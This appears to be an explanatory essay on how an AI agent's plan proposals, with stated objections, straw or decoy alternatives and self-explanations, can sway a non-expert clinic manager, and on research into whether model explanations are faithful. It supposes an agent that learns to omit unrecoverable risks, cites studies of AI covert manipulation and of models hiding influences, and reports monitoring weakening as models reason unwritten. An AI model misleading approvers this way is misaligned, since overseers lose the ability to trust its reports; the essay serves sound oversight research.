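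Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a hospital project for 18 months as a team built software to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians came to trust the predictions once they could compare them with their own assessments, and a simple graph was enough for this. The study covered nine infants and examined trust, so it doesn't show that the clinicians' decisions improved. The clinicians also had expertise to compare with the software's output, while the clinic's manager has none in databases.

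An agent whose job is to submit one plan can't fully follow Miller's proposal. It could instead present three options, with evidence for and against each: the weekend move, running both systems for two weeks, and a move that keeps the old copy for a month. The manager would then choose a plan rather than approve one. That takes longer, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a better choice.

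### How specific a prompt should be

The 30-second wait didn't direct people to any particular step or fact. The what-if prompt directed them to a step but left them to work out what might be wrong with it. The options in the assumptions prompt sometimes pointed to the fact that mattered, which may be why that group did best in the raw results.

Whoever writes such a pointed question must already suspect the flaw. Asking "What does this step assume?" doesn't require that suspicion, but a tired manager can answer "that the conversion works" and move on.

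The agent could base a better question on what it knows. It can list the fields that have no match in the new system without understanding what they are for. The screen could then show the list with the question, "Does anyone at the clinic use these fields?" The manager can ask reception, whose answer would show whether the plan is sound or drops the interpreter notes.

A question about fields won't help if the real problem is that patients will receive every reminder twice, and it may distract from that problem. Adding more questions would not obviously help. People who answered both of Ghosh and colleagues' prompts found them more demanding than the assumptions prompt alone, and their feedback was no more accurate. The clinic's one question should probably be about what couldn't be recovered after Monday's deletion.

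## How stated objections and alternatives can persuade

The clinic's agent could comply with a rule requiring an alternative and an objection by adding these entries to the same five steps:

> I considered having reception copy every appointment into the new system by hand. I rejected this alternative because it would take weeks and lead to typing errors. The strongest objection to my plan is that patients cannot book online over the weekend. But the clinic is closed then and online booking reopens at 07:00 on Monday, so the inconvenience will be small.

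Copying the records by hand is a straw alternative, an option so poor that nobody would seriously choose it. The objection is real but easy to answer, and the entries leave out the deletion of the old copy. A manager might find nothing false in the entries and approve the plan more readily than if the agent had submitted only the five steps.

### Objections with and without answers

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the case for its conclusion, and two-sided if it also mentions the case against. Some two-sided messages refute the opposing arguments, as the new entries do. Others leave them unanswered, as the agent did earlier when it admitted that a wrongly mapped field could not be recovered once the old copy was gone.

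Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found that messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that left objections unanswered were less persuasive. Daniel O'Keefe reached the same conclusion in a larger meta-analysis in 1999. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) reports that the average effect, compared with one-sided messages, was r = 0.08 across 42 studies when objections were refuted and r = −0.05 across 65 studies when they were left unanswered.

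These correlations are small. If about half of all readers accept a conclusion, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% accept it when the message refutes an objection and 46% when the message is one-sided. When the message raises an objection without answering it, 47.5% accept the conclusion, compared with 52.5% for a one-sided message.

Comparing averages from different sets of studies can mislead, because the topics and audiences also differ. Allen and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, therefore compared all three kinds of message directly, using 17 messages. Messages that refuted objections were again the most persuasive, and those that left objections unanswered were the least.

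The two effects cancel when researchers pool messages that answer the objections they raise with messages that don't. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages and found an average difference of almost exactly zero. They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in similar new studies. The table gives their results for four choices a writer can make. A positive correlation means the first version persuaded more.

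| Versions compared | Studies | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Explicit or implicit arguments | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The first interval is wide enough that mentioning objections could noticeably help one plan and hurt another, so nobody can predict from the average how a manager will react to a particular objection.

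The last two rows suggest another reason why refuted objections persuade. Each answer to an objection is one more argument for the plan. Adding evidence persuaded people about as much as strengthening the arguments did, though the comparison is rough because the two rows come from experiments with different designs. An agent might therefore gain as much approval by answering several minor objections as by fixing the plan.

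### Credibility and unfamiliar objections

Admitting a weakness may make a speaker seem more honest without making the message more persuasive. According to *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness*, people tend to find the source of a two-sided message more credible but view the message itself less favourably. But the gain in credibility is not guaranteed. In the thesis *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, Weston predicted several effects of this kind and found none.

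The effect may also depend on who seems to be speaking. In *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, Ou, Ho and Wijaya had chatbots correct false claims about meat grown from cells. People found two-sided corrections more credible when cues presented the chatbot as an expert, and this credibility affected their attitudes to the meat. A manager who knows little about databases will probably regard the agent as the expert. If the manager trusts the agent more because of its admissions, they may read its next plan less carefully. An experiment with a single message would miss this effect.

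Earlier research had suggested that two-sided messages work best on people who start out disagreeing. Weston also concluded that this holds only if the message leaves out objections the audience hasn't already heard. Those unfamiliar objections are the useful ones for an approver. The manager already knows that patients can't book while online booking is closed, but may never have considered that record counts can't reveal a dropped field. An agent that had learned which objections win approval would tend to mention the first and omit the second.

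### Adding an option that nobody wants

Alternatives can persuade as well, because people's choice between two options can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose a manager cares only about how many extra hours staff must work and how long the old copy stays available. These figures are invented:

| Option | Extra staff hours | Days the old copy is available |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend move | 6 | 3 |
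| Two weeks in parallel | 40 | 14 |
| Midweek move | 10 | 2 |
| Overnight move | 2 | 0 |

The manager has a real choice between the weekend move and two weeks in parallel, since each is better in one respect. Adding the midweek move shouldn't affect that choice, because it is worse than the weekend move in both respects, though it still takes fewer staff hours than running the systems in parallel. But adding such an option makes people more likely to choose the one that clearly beats it, which is called the attraction effect. If 50 of 100 managers would choose the weekend move from the first two options, perhaps 59 would choose it from the first three.

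Those nine extra managers match the average result of the original experiments, reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982). Students chose among products such as cars, beers and restaurants. When an inferior option was added, the share choosing the option that beat it rose by about nine percentage points.

People often favour a middle option, so adding an extreme option can make the one that is now in the middle more popular. This is called the compromise effect. If the agent lists the overnight move in place of the midweek one, the weekend move falls in the middle on both staff hours and days of backup. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky offered people cameras at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they added a camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest.

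Choosing the middle option can be sensible when people don't know what is normal. A manager who doesn't know how long clinics usually keep an old database might take the range of options as a clue. But the agent decides which options to list, so the clue is only as reliable as the agent's reasons for listing them.

### Where the attraction effect fails

Psychologists and marketing researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside such experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and found the effect mainly when people compared options described by numbers. It usually disappeared when they saw pictures or experienced the products. That year, Yang and Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it succeeded.

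Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these tests lacked the conditions the effect needs. For example, people have to notice that one option beats another, and they must not already have a strong preference. They may be right, but then the effect is narrower than its fame suggests. Plans with a table of hours and days come closer to the conditions in which it appears than plans that describe alternatives in a sentence or two.

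An approver can also refuse every option. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson found that letting people reject all the options weakened the compromise effect but strengthened the attraction effect. A manager torn between the weekend move and parallel running might put off the decision, but adding an option that is plainly worse than the weekend move gives the manager an easy reason to choose the weekend move.

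The attraction effect may not extend to AI decision models. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested one such model, Jev, on tasks that included sorting bank customers' questions into categories. When the list gained an option resembling a wrong answer, the model became less likely to choose that wrong answer, the opposite of what the attraction effect predicts. The top choice changed in 5–6% of cases for most kinds of added option and in 15% when the new option was a near copy. Overall accuracy barely changed. An office that uses a model to screen plans would therefore have to test that model separately, since experiments on people could wrongly predict the direction of the effect.

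### One real option

The hand-copying alternative in the clinic's plan is too crude to produce either effect in its usual form. The manager sees no serious rival to the weekend move, so hand-copying has no second option to draw the manager away from. It is dangerous because it takes the place of an alternative that might have changed the manager's mind, such as keeping the old copy for a month.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described the same practice among officials in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). Departments would submit a list with only one acceptable option and put it in the middle so that it was easy to find. Kissinger joked that the classic list would offer nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

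An option's place in the middle hardly matters on a list like that, since nobody would choose either extreme wherever it appeared. The president appears to have a choice, but the department has already made it. A straw alternative may do little to lower the reader's confidence, like the Florida Marlins in the baseball study.

Officials write such memos deliberately, but a language model might produce straw alternatives out of habit. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. Its frequency rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, and was higher still in papers GPT models had written. Two experienced researchers, who didn't know where each passage came from, were annoyed by about one in ten of the 2026 uses and almost none of the 2019 ones. They more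 often judged the annoying uses to be rejecting a straw man, a position no competent author would hold.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that raters whose preferences are used to train models favoured responses containing the phrase. Reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, favoured them too. Instructing a model to be honest made it use the phrase more. The researchers suspect that training on comparisons between single responses encourages the habit, because rejecting a bad idea looks careful once and becomes tiresome only when repeated. A phrase in a research paper is very different from an alternative in a plan, but if raters reward the appearance of having rejected something, a rule that requires rejected alternatives could also encourage that appearance.

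A serious alternative has a different effect. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 192 young adults name a major decision they were facing, such as whether to study or take a job. Some then talked with AI-generated versions of their older selves who had taken one or both of the paths they were considering. One group also talked with an older self who had taken a third path the AI had suggested.

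In that group, 20.0% chose the third path, whereas 2.7% of a control group ended up with a new option. People who met an older self representing only one path moved towards it, while those who met both changed their minds in both directions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues could not say whether anyone chose better, because the outcomes would not be known for decades. Their results suggest that a well-developed alternative, unlike the hand-copying entry, can compete with the options people started with.

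### When advisers disclose a conflict

An agent that states an objection to its own plan discloses a reason against following it. Experiments have studied a related disclosure, in which human advisers reveal that they gain if the other person makes a mistake. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers examined the jars more closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. One group of guessers knew that their adviser wanted a high guess.

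| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advice had risen by $4, so they guessed higher than people who had received no warning, and earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had fair warning, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

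Later experiments had mixed results. Cain and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011 when people estimated house prices. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their result in their paper's title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved.

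Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. People trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A manager is less likely to worry about insulting an agent, so this problem may matter more when a colleague presents the agent's plan.

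The exaggeration is harder to rule out. If training rewarded approval, and plans that admitted a small flaw while overstating their benefits won more of it, a model could learn to do both without any feeling of moral licence. Nobody has shown that this happens with plan proposals. Disclosure could also have the opposite effect, as in *Nothing to Declare*. An agent that has to write "the error would be unrecoverable" might instead keep the old copy so that it has no such risk to admit.

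Language models can steer people when someone gives them a reason to. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial decisions with an AI adviser. They switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the adviser covertly manipulated them and in 28.3% when it was neutral. Participants received no warning, so the experiment did not test whether disclosure would have protected them.

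### When higher acceptance is justified

A correct answer to an objection can give people a good reason to accept a plan. If the manager would have refused the weekend move because patients couldn't book on Saturday, learning that booking reopens on Monday should make approval more likely. Higher acceptance is a problem only if acceptance of unsound plans also rises.

The meta-analyses can't settle the matter, because the underlying studies measured how far people moved towards a conclusion, whether or not it was true. O'Keefe draws the fairly optimistic lesson that honesty and persuasion need not conflict, since dealing with objections is part of arguing responsibly and people who do it tend to persuade more. O'Keefe also points to many experiments in which people who thought harder about a message became more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. A careful approver should therefore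 gain more from a sound answer than from a hollow one.

That reassurance depends on the approver reading carefully. A hurried manager may see an objection and an answer in the plan and take them as evidence that somebody has checked for problems.

Experiments show that explanations from language models can help or hurt people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI's help. When they saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of wrong ones. When they also saw a written explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though they still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

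*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found, less encouragingly, that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including incorrect ones, though visible inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that overreliance. This difference may arise because readers of a logic question have everything they need to check an explanation. The clinic's manager is worse off, because the interpreter notes are in a database the manager has never opened, and the plan can be consistent without them.

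Neither experiment tested stated objections, but together they suggest that an answer to an objection is more useful if the approver can check it. The answer, like the objection, also has to depend on whether the plan is sound, which "The clinic is closed at weekends" does not. Suppose the agent had instead objected that the conversion could lose data, and answered, "Every field in the old system has a match in the new one, and the list is attached." That would make a manager more willing to approve the plan, and rightly so if it were true. In the unsound version, the attached list would show one old field without a match.

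## Whether an AI's stated reasons reflect how it chose

The manager can check an attached list of fields against the two databases. The agent's claims about itself are harder to check, such as "I considered running both systems for two weeks" or the claim that it rejected this option because double entry takes staff time.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the system's choice. A reason can be sensible and well written without being faithful.

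### Considered, caused and true

The extra entries in the clinic's plan raise three separate questions. Did the agent consider the alternative before it settled on the weekend move? Did the reason it gives cause it to reject the alternative? Is what it says true?

Whether a stated reason is true and whether it influenced the choice are separate questions. An agent might choose the weekend move at once and think of the two-week overlap only when the form asks for alternatives. If it then wrote that it rejected the overlap because double entry takes staff time, the claim about staff time would be true but would have played no part in the choice. Another agent might reject the overlap because it believes the old system's licence runs out on Saturday, and say so. That would accurately report why it made the choice, even if the licence in fact runs until March.

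An objection can be useful even if it never influenced the agent. If a record count can't reveal a wrongly mapped field, the manager has reason to keep the old copy, whether or not the agent gave the problem any weight. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people should treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how it decided.

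Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong when the explanation is an objection the manager can verify, but it is right when the manager uses the stated reason to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the manager replies that a temp can handle the double entry, and expects the agent to propose a different plan. That will work only if the agent ruled out the overlap because of staff time.

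### Alternatives weighed out of sight

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text compares the weekend move with an overlap before the agent drafts its plan, the manager has fairly good evidence that the agent considered both. If the text never mentions an overlap, the agent may have invented the alternative afterwards to fill in the form, but the omission is becoming weaker evidence of this because models can now do a lot of reasoning without writing any of it down.

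The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

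Other researchers have found the same trend with broader sets of tasks. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon without written reasoning at roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that it had doubled about once a year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gave a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The range is imprecise because Astra solved nearly every task in the test, but even the low end is a much bigger jump than the earlier trend would predict.

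Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also improve it. Developers have many other reasons to improve initial training.

Skill at maths puzzles doesn't translate directly into skill at planning a database move. But comparing two ways of switching booking systems takes little thinking, and an agent could plausibly do it without writing any of it down. Not mentioning the overlap is therefore weak evidence that the agent never considered it. The manager may also not get to read the reasoning. According to Astra's model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing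 when AISI ran long simulated cyber tasks through the user interface for programmers.

The agent's actions before it drafted the plan may be more informative than its stated reasons. If the session log shows that the agent checked whether the old system could stay open past Friday, it was probably considering keeping both systems running. An agent that added this alternative as an afterthought would have had less reason to check.

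### Supplying the missing fact

A log can prove that the agent considered the overlap without showing why it chose something else. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a direct test for one kind of reason. A language model chooses among several candidates, each with a short profile, and then names one it rejected and what that profile lacked. Rastogi adds a sentence containing the missing fact to the profile and asks the model to choose again, without showing it the earlier answer. If the model rejected the candidate because that fact was missing, adding it should make the model more likely to pick that candidate.

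In one case, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was asked whether the director of *The Hole* or of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Given profiles of six films, it chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010, which supplied the information the model had said was missing. Asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

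A faithful explanation can still reflect poor judgment. Here the stated reason apparently did affect the choice, but it was a bad reason. The question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*, so a careful reader would have rejected that film whatever its profile contained.

A model might also switch because any new sentence draws its attention to a candidate. To check for this, Rastogi made a second version that added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, in this case about a season of Chilean football. Two further versions put the same sentences in the profile of a film the model had never mentioned. If a director's date of death really matters to the model's choice, adding it should help any candidate whose profile lacks it, including one the model didn't single out. In the film example, only the missing fact in the named rival's profile changed the answer. Rastogi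 also repeated every question without edits, and the models always gave their original choice, so random variation can't explain the switches.

The table covers the largest of Rastogi's three runs, which had three parts. Each cell gives the number of cases in which only the first version drew the model to the edited candidate, then the number in which only the second did. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second. An asterisk marks results that remain reliable after correction for Rastogi's twelve comparisons.

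| Versions compared | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the named rival | 25 to 7 (3.57)* | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 13 to 4 (3.25) | 22 to 5 (4.40)* |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the named rival or the unmentioned option | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 11 to 9 (1.22) | 36 to 9 (4.00)* |

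The odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26) is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and it holds up when any one of the three models is left out. But the missing fact made a net difference in just 18 of about 380 cases, or just under 5%. In more than 90% of cases, the two sentences led to the same result. Some of the reasons given in those cases may still be true, since a candidate with several faults may remain unattractive after losing one.

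The result did not replicate reliably with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options. Both attempts found an effect in the same direction and may have been too small. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned option. There was no reliable effect there with four options, and the effect with six options disappears if one model, Mistral 7B, is left out.

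The strongest result is that, with six options, an irrelevant sentence led the model to choose the named rival four times as often as the unmentioned option. The named rival is usually the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the model choose it. Anyone who only supplied the missing fact and saw the model change its mind would therefore overestimate how much the stated reason affected the choice.

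The comparison with an irrelevant sentence deals with that problem but introduces another, because the missing facts came from similar profiles and tended to fit the text more smoothly than the irrelevant sentences did. Among the cases where the two were closest in fit, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer reliable. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

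It is much easier to check whether the reasons were true. About 32% of the specific rejections complained that a profile lacked something it contained. Asking for reasons didn't change this share, but it produced many more reasons. In a pilot with 40 questions, the models volunteered a specific rejection for 20.8% of items and gave one for 72.5% when asked. If agents behave the same way, requiring reasons will produce more false ones as well as more true ones. A manager could catch many of the false ones by checking the document the agent is complaining about.

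Rastogi tested only small, open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia questions about films and people. The larger models behind current agents may well misread short profiles less often. The 32% figure is therefore weak evidence about the clinic's agent, but the same method would work on that agent.

### Asking what would change the answer

The manager could also ask the agent directly, "What would have to be different for you to choose the overlap?" In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked this sort of question of seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. They then changed the details to try to reverse their own prediction.

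Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education. The researchers could therefore ask a model about every possible combination and find out exactly where its answer changed. They checked whether the model's proposed case really reversed its prediction when the model saw it afresh. If it did, they measured how far the model had overshot:

> excess distance = distance to the proposed case − distance to the nearest case that reverses the answer

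On this scale, 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other.

When the models were free to make any change, they nearly always proposed one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. All of o3's proposals reversed its predictions, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the biggest house in the data in 46% of cases, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such a house would obviously be expensive, so the answer doesn't show what is enough for o3 to predict a price above $1.5 million.

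When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of proposals that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found a smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time. Unstable answers don't seem to explain the failures, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed proposals failed with every wording.

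The clinic's agent could make either mistake. It could tell the manager that it would choose the overlap if double entry took no time, the calendars could never disagree and the old system were free, which is probably true but doesn't help. Or it could name a precise threshold, such as 20 minutes of double entry a day, and still choose the weekend move after the manager cut the time to 15 minutes.

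### Predicting a model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explain their answers.

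Another model then acted as the observer. It saw a question and the first model's answer, and predicted how that model would answer a second question that differed in one or two details. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used five different observers and 7,000 pairs of questions, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

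> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 87% with them, the gain is 7 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 35%.

Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so for the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

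A model's own explanations were also more helpful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. If they were only inventing plausible explanations, stronger models should have invented better ones.

Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

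The two studies are compatible because they set different standards. The 2025 study required a model to locate the exact point at which its answer would change, while the 2026 study only required its explanation to improve an observer's predictions. Someone who turns down a flat because of traffic noise helps a friend predict that they will turn down another flat on a main road, even if they can't say how many decibels they would tolerate. The explanations in the 2026 study also corrected only one-third of the wrong predictions, which is consistent with models misjudging their own limits.

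At the clinic, the agent's stated reason, "double entry takes staff time", probably helps somewhat in predicting how it would treat other plans that create work for reception. It is a poor guide to how much work would change its choice. The observers in the study were language models, and a busy manager might learn less from the same explanations.

### Influences that go unmentioned

A model can give a reason that helps predict its behaviour and still leave out something that influenced it more. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had picked a certain answer, which was always wrong. In three small open models, the sentence made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. When explaining their choices, three of the four models tested gave the expert as the reason at most 1.8% of the time, and the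 other did so 6.4% of the time.

Eftekharizadeh argues that behaviour alone can't reveal what happened inside the model, because two different causes would produce the same text. The process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the expert's influence and worked backwards from the answer to a reason, or it may have drawn on that influence without mentioning it.

Looking inside the models did not settle the question either. Eftekharizadeh tried three standard methods: finding the components that seemed responsible for the explanation, copying internal activity from one run into another, and finding a pattern of activity that revealed the expert's answer. In the three main models, each method gave an encouraging result that then failed a stricter check. In the most promising case, altering the pattern had a large effect, but altering a pattern fitted to scrambled data had 61–76%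 of that effect. A fourth model passed one of the checks, though the alterations being compared differed in size. These results leave a link between the influence and the explanation unproven, but they do not rule one out.

If the manager's instructions mention that a consultant likes the idea of a weekend move, and this decides the matter, a plan that mentions only staff time leaves the approver without the real reason. That is true whether the agent has this information and omits it or can't access it. The distinction matters more to developers, because an agent that has the information might learn to disclose it, while one that can't access it would need a different remedy.

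Wording can also affect what models report about their own state. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task. They reported less distress after using a tool that was described as restoring their equilibrium but did nothing to help.

### Training models to disclose influences

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to make models' explanations more faithful by rewarding honest disclosure. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switch to "to take credit" if the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second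 answer would mention the secrecy.

The training gave a model one point whenever its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and nothing otherwise. The model therefore couldn't score well by mentioning every insertion.

The score was the correlation between influence and mention, which is 1 if a model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answers and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to them. Two models with 8 billion parameters scored near zero before training and as high as 0.664 after it. On question types not included in the training, the highest score was 0.691.

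Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but were still poor at mentioning the same influences when explaining their decisions. A model may therefore leave an influence out of its explanation even if it can identify that influence when asked. The clinic's manager thus has a reason to ask pointed questions, such as "Did the consultant's opinion affect your plan?", though an agent without this training might not answer them accurately.

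The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. Training on random insertions slightly improved one model's disclosure of the effect of phrases that expressed a user's bias, but not the other's. Training on those phrases didn't help either model disclose the effect of random insertions. Developers would have to guess which influences matter in real plans and train for each of them. The method also needs an influence that researchers can add and remove, which is easy with a word in a question but much harder with a habit the model picked up in its original training.

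### How people compare

People also explain their choices badly, so an AI system should not be compared with a person who has perfect insight. The best-known statement of the problem is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

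Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, so they infer a cause from general beliefs about what would be sensible, such as the quality of the knit when choosing stockings. If the real cause happens to be a sensible one, the explanation will be right even though the person didn't observe the cause. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson reported that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

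The models that followed the fictitious expert and then gave other reasons look very much like the shoppers. But the 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues also compared insiders with outsiders, and the insiders did better. This doesn't establish that models know themselves better than people do, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which the real influence was hard to guess, while the questions in the 2026 study listed every relevant detail. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but they don't show that people usually are.

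A colleague who proposed the weekend move might therefore be no more reliable than the agent about why they rejected the overlap. They might even defend a choice they hadn't made, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments. But anyone who has the agent's original instructions can change one fact and ask for the plan again hundreds of times, each time with no memory of the earlier attempts, which isn't possible with a colleague.

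### Testing the clinic agent's reason

The agent said it rejected the two-week overlap because double entry takes staff time and the two calendars could stop matching. A Rastogi-style test would remove both problems and check whether the agent changed its plan.

The testers would start from the manager's original instructions and add short descriptions of several options, including the overlap. One version would add this sentence to the description of the overlap: "An add-on copies every booking into the other system at once." A second would instead add a sentence of similar length that is irrelevant to the decision, such as "Both systems show the clinic's address on every page." A third would add neither. The agent would write each plan in a new session, with no record of its earlier choice and no access to the real databases.

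As in Rastogi's study, the testers should also attach both sentences to an option that the agent never mentioned. One such option is to switch to the new system and have reception copy each day's bookings back into the old one for a month. This also requires extra typing, so an agent whose choices depend on staff time should rate it higher if an add-on does the copying.

Agents don't always produce the same plan from the same instructions, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a single run is poor evidence of faithfulness. They also note that asking a model for an explanation can affect its decision. The testers should run each version many times and ask for alternatives and reasons in every run. About 60 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in how often the agent chose the overlap.

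These invented figures illustrate three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Overlap chosen, nothing added | With the irrelevant sentence | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons matter | 10% | 12% | 45% |
| Any extra attention helps | 10% | 30% | 31% |
| Removing the reasons changes nothing | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The last outcome would be the hardest to interpret. The agent may have made up its reasons, or they may have been real but accompanied by an unstated one that was enough to rule out the overlap. The testers could check by looking for an influence the agent hadn't mentioned. Suppose the manager's instructions included "I'd like this finished by Monday". If the testers deleted that line, added the sentence about the add-on, and found that the agent now often chose the overlap, the deadline had been helping to rule it out. The plan should have said so, so that the manager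 could decide whether Monday really mattered.

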